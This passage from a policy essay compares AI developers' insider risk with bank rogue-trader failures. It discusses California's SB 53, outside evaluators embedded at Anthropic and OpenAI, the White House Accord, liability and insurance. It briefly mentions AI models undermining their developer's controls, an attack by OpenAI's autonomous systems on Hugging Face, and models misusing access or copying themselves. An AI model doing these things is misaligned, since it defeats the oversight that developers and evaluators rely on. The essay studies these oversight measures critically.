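The last row matters because most known cases involving employees concern secrets other than weights. Neither the former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets nor the recording device allegedly hidden at OpenAI would have led to a report in California.

Banks record losses of €20,000 or more, yet 119 of them found only about 32 internal frauds a year in their trading businesses. A database limited to incidents that cause death or injury may stay almost empty. California also keeps the reports out of its public records and publishes only an anonymous annual summary. ORX can remove the names from a million bank losses and still leave researchers plenty to study. But if California had only two incidents from a handful of famous companies, it would have to leave out nearly everything useful to keep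 readers from guessing which company was involved.

A company may also hide an incident, much as a bank manager may hide a loss in another budget. SB 53 lets the public report incidents too, and the code requires companies to monitor the press and incident databases and to give users a way to report problems. These channels could reveal a model that misbehaves with customers, but they are much less likely to reveal that an employee has copied the weights.

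A separate duty in SB 53 comes closer to covering the conditions that precede a loss. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the California Legislature. The developer writes the assessment itself, but the state would still learn from a good summary what access the models had before anything went wrong, as the Bank of England could have learned about Leeson from the audit of August 1994.

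### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", citing as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

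Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

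METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the removal and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

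An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had formally worse terms, because the reviewers worked only from a report that Anthropic had written and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review. But the amount of missing text is a poor measure of evaluators' independence, because those who see more secrets have more to leave out.

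### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

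Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's controls, whether models undermine those controls during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

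Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but are not allowed to publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction for anyone studying insider risk, because a developer's internal models are the ones with access to its research. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, but Transluce takes no other payment from it. Transluce also states that its access is not "employee-like".

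OpenAI also controls much of what its employees can tell the assessors. Apollo may talk to approved staff, but if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions.

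In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

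The bank cases strongly support Von Arx's objection. At Barings, the clearest warnings came in conversation. Colleagues told the auditors that Leeson was too dominant, and settlement staff joked about how badly Singapore was run. An assessor who could speak only to approved employees, and could not read their messages, would probably have met the managers who believed the positions offset each other. The restrictions may protect trade secrets and employees' privacy, but OpenAI could address much of that concern by limiting what assessors publish instead of what they hear.

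### How far they resemble bank examiners

| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Company's commitment | Agreement with the company |
| What they can see | Whatever they need for the examination | Much the same as the company's own risk teams | Models, records and staff agreed for each project |
| Publication | Normally none | Findings, with some evidence removed | Reports, with confidential information removed |
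| Power to order a repair | Yes | No | No |

Bank examiners normally keep their findings secret, but they can still be effective because they can order a bank to change. A private evaluator can only publish a criticism or leave, so a restriction on publishing weakens it more than it would weaken an examiner.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants, and METR's people are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accounting firm with comparable ties to a client might have to turn down the audit.

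A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that it would have no veto, which answers part of the criticism. METR also showed that it was willing to embarrass its host when it told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed. But neither fact gives METR the power to separate two duties or take away a model's permissions. Public examiners can miss problems too. Daiwa moved its traders out of sight during an American examination, and the FSA accepted UBS's plans for dealing with rogue traders a few months before Adoboli began his unauthorized trading. But a government can prosecute a bank that lies to its examiners, as the American authorities did with Daiwa.

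Anthropic seems to accept that a voluntary arrangement is not enough. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support outside evaluators, including who should pay them and how to keep them independent.

The announced work also covers only half of the insider problem. OpenAI says its first assessments concern the alignment of models, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, and the safeguards around them. None of the four projects examines whether an employee could steal a model's weights, which is the kind of question a supervisor at Barings would have started with.

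### Controls by the end of January

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is the nearest American counterpart to the Basel Committee's 1998 principles for internal control. Its commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic describes one as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

The White House announced deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

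The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before anyone settles the minimum those auditors might check. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will also end before the standards are due. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the Accord. He considers this plausible, although the agreements fall short of Altman's own promise. If an assessment of only one training run or one set of tests is enough, a company can have an outside auditor without any audit of its security.

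Under the 1998 principles, a supervisor was supposed to make a bank with inadequate controls improve them immediately, but some banks ignored the principles anyway. The Accord asks for similar things from companies that have no such supervisor, so its effect depends heavily on how specific the standards are. A requirement to "manage insider risk" would be easy to satisfy on paper. An auditor could test a rule that no employee or model may copy the weights without a second person's approval.

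The EU code is already more specific about employees. According to ASIS International, a security professionals' association, companies that follow the code must run background checks on anyone who might get access to unreleased weights, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, isolate models so that they cannot easily copy themselves elsewhere, and check training data for signs of tampering. Background checks are probably the weakest of these measures, since most known insiders turned harmful only after they were hired.

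### Who bears the loss

A capital charge on AI developers would face a difficulty that banks did not have, because a developer might not bear the losses it helped cause. Leeson's losses fell on Barings automatically, because Barings owed the money. If a thief steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks, most of the harm falls on the victims, and the developer's reserve stays intact unless a court or a statute makes it pay. A court might decide that the thief caused the harm, rather than the developer's poor security. Even if the developer had to pay, the harm might exceed everything it owns.

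Suppose the chance of a theft is 2 per cent a year, and a developer can halve it by spending $100 million a year on security. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and would cost everyone else $30 billion. Counting all the victims, the spending saves an average of:

(2% − 1%) × $31 billion = $310 million a year

It is clearly worth the money. The table shows how the decision looks to the developer.

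| What the developer would pay for | Average yearly saving from better security |
|---|---|
| Its own lost business only | $10 million |
| The same, with a compulsory reserve of $2 billion but no liability to victims | $10 million |
| All harm, until its total resources of $5 billion run out | $50 million |
| All harm, until its total resources of $20 billion run out | $200 million |
| Its own lost business, plus insurance for all harm to others at a price that follows the risk | $310 million |

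The reserve in the second row changes nothing, because nobody has a claim on it. Liability has some effect. The richer company in the fourth row would buy the security even though it could not compensate everybody, which supports the reply that a price on risk can change conduct without covering the whole loss. But the company that controls the risk must bear that price, and in the third row the price is still too low, because the smaller company would rather go bankrupt in a rare bad year than spend $100 million in every good year.

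Legal scholars have proposed ways to close this gap. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, so that developers pay in advance for the risk of disasters too large to compensate. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a system modeled on nuclear power, in which developers would have strict but limited liability for catastrophic losses and would have to insure it. Trout expects the insurers to monitor the developers.

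Both proposals start from the harm that an AI system does to outsiders, and neither singles out theft or sabotage by insiders. That may be an advantage, because a developer that must pay for the harm has a reason to stop every cause of it, including those no regulator has thought to list. The weakness is that victims of a cyberattack would have to prove that the attacker used a stolen model and whose model it was.

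### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance requires insurers who are willing to sell it, and some have begun to cover ordinary AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for companies whose chatbots make costly mistakes. The policy pays only if the tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected.

Insurers have been more reluctant to cover larger risks. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, far less than it might need for the lawsuits it faced, and had discussed setting aside investors' money to insure itself. The lawsuits mostly concerned matters such as copyright rather than insiders. A month later the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some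 policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could survive a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

Kalinich's objection applies to AI models as insiders. Calomiris and Herring could recommend insurance for banks because frauds at different firms are largely unrelated. But if one copy of a model misuses its access, other copies may do so at the same time and for the same reason.

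Thefts by employees at different companies are less closely related, but there are too few leading developers to spread the cost. If five of them each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing $30 billion of harm, the insurer needs average premiums of:

5 × 1% × $30 billion = $1.5 billion a year

A single theft would use up twenty years of premiums, and could happen in the first year. Cover of $300 million is easier to supply but has little influence on security. In the earlier example, halving the chance of theft would cost $100 million but reduce the expected claims on such a policy by only $3 million a year.

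The insurer would also have to know that the chance had fallen from 2 to 1 per cent, which it could not learn from such a short record of thefts. Goodhart had much the same doubt about bank insurance. An insurer could instead base the premium on how many people can access the weights and whether any of them can copy the weights acting alone. To check this, it would need inspectors with at least as much access as METR has at Anthropic, and considerably more than the assessors have at OpenAI.
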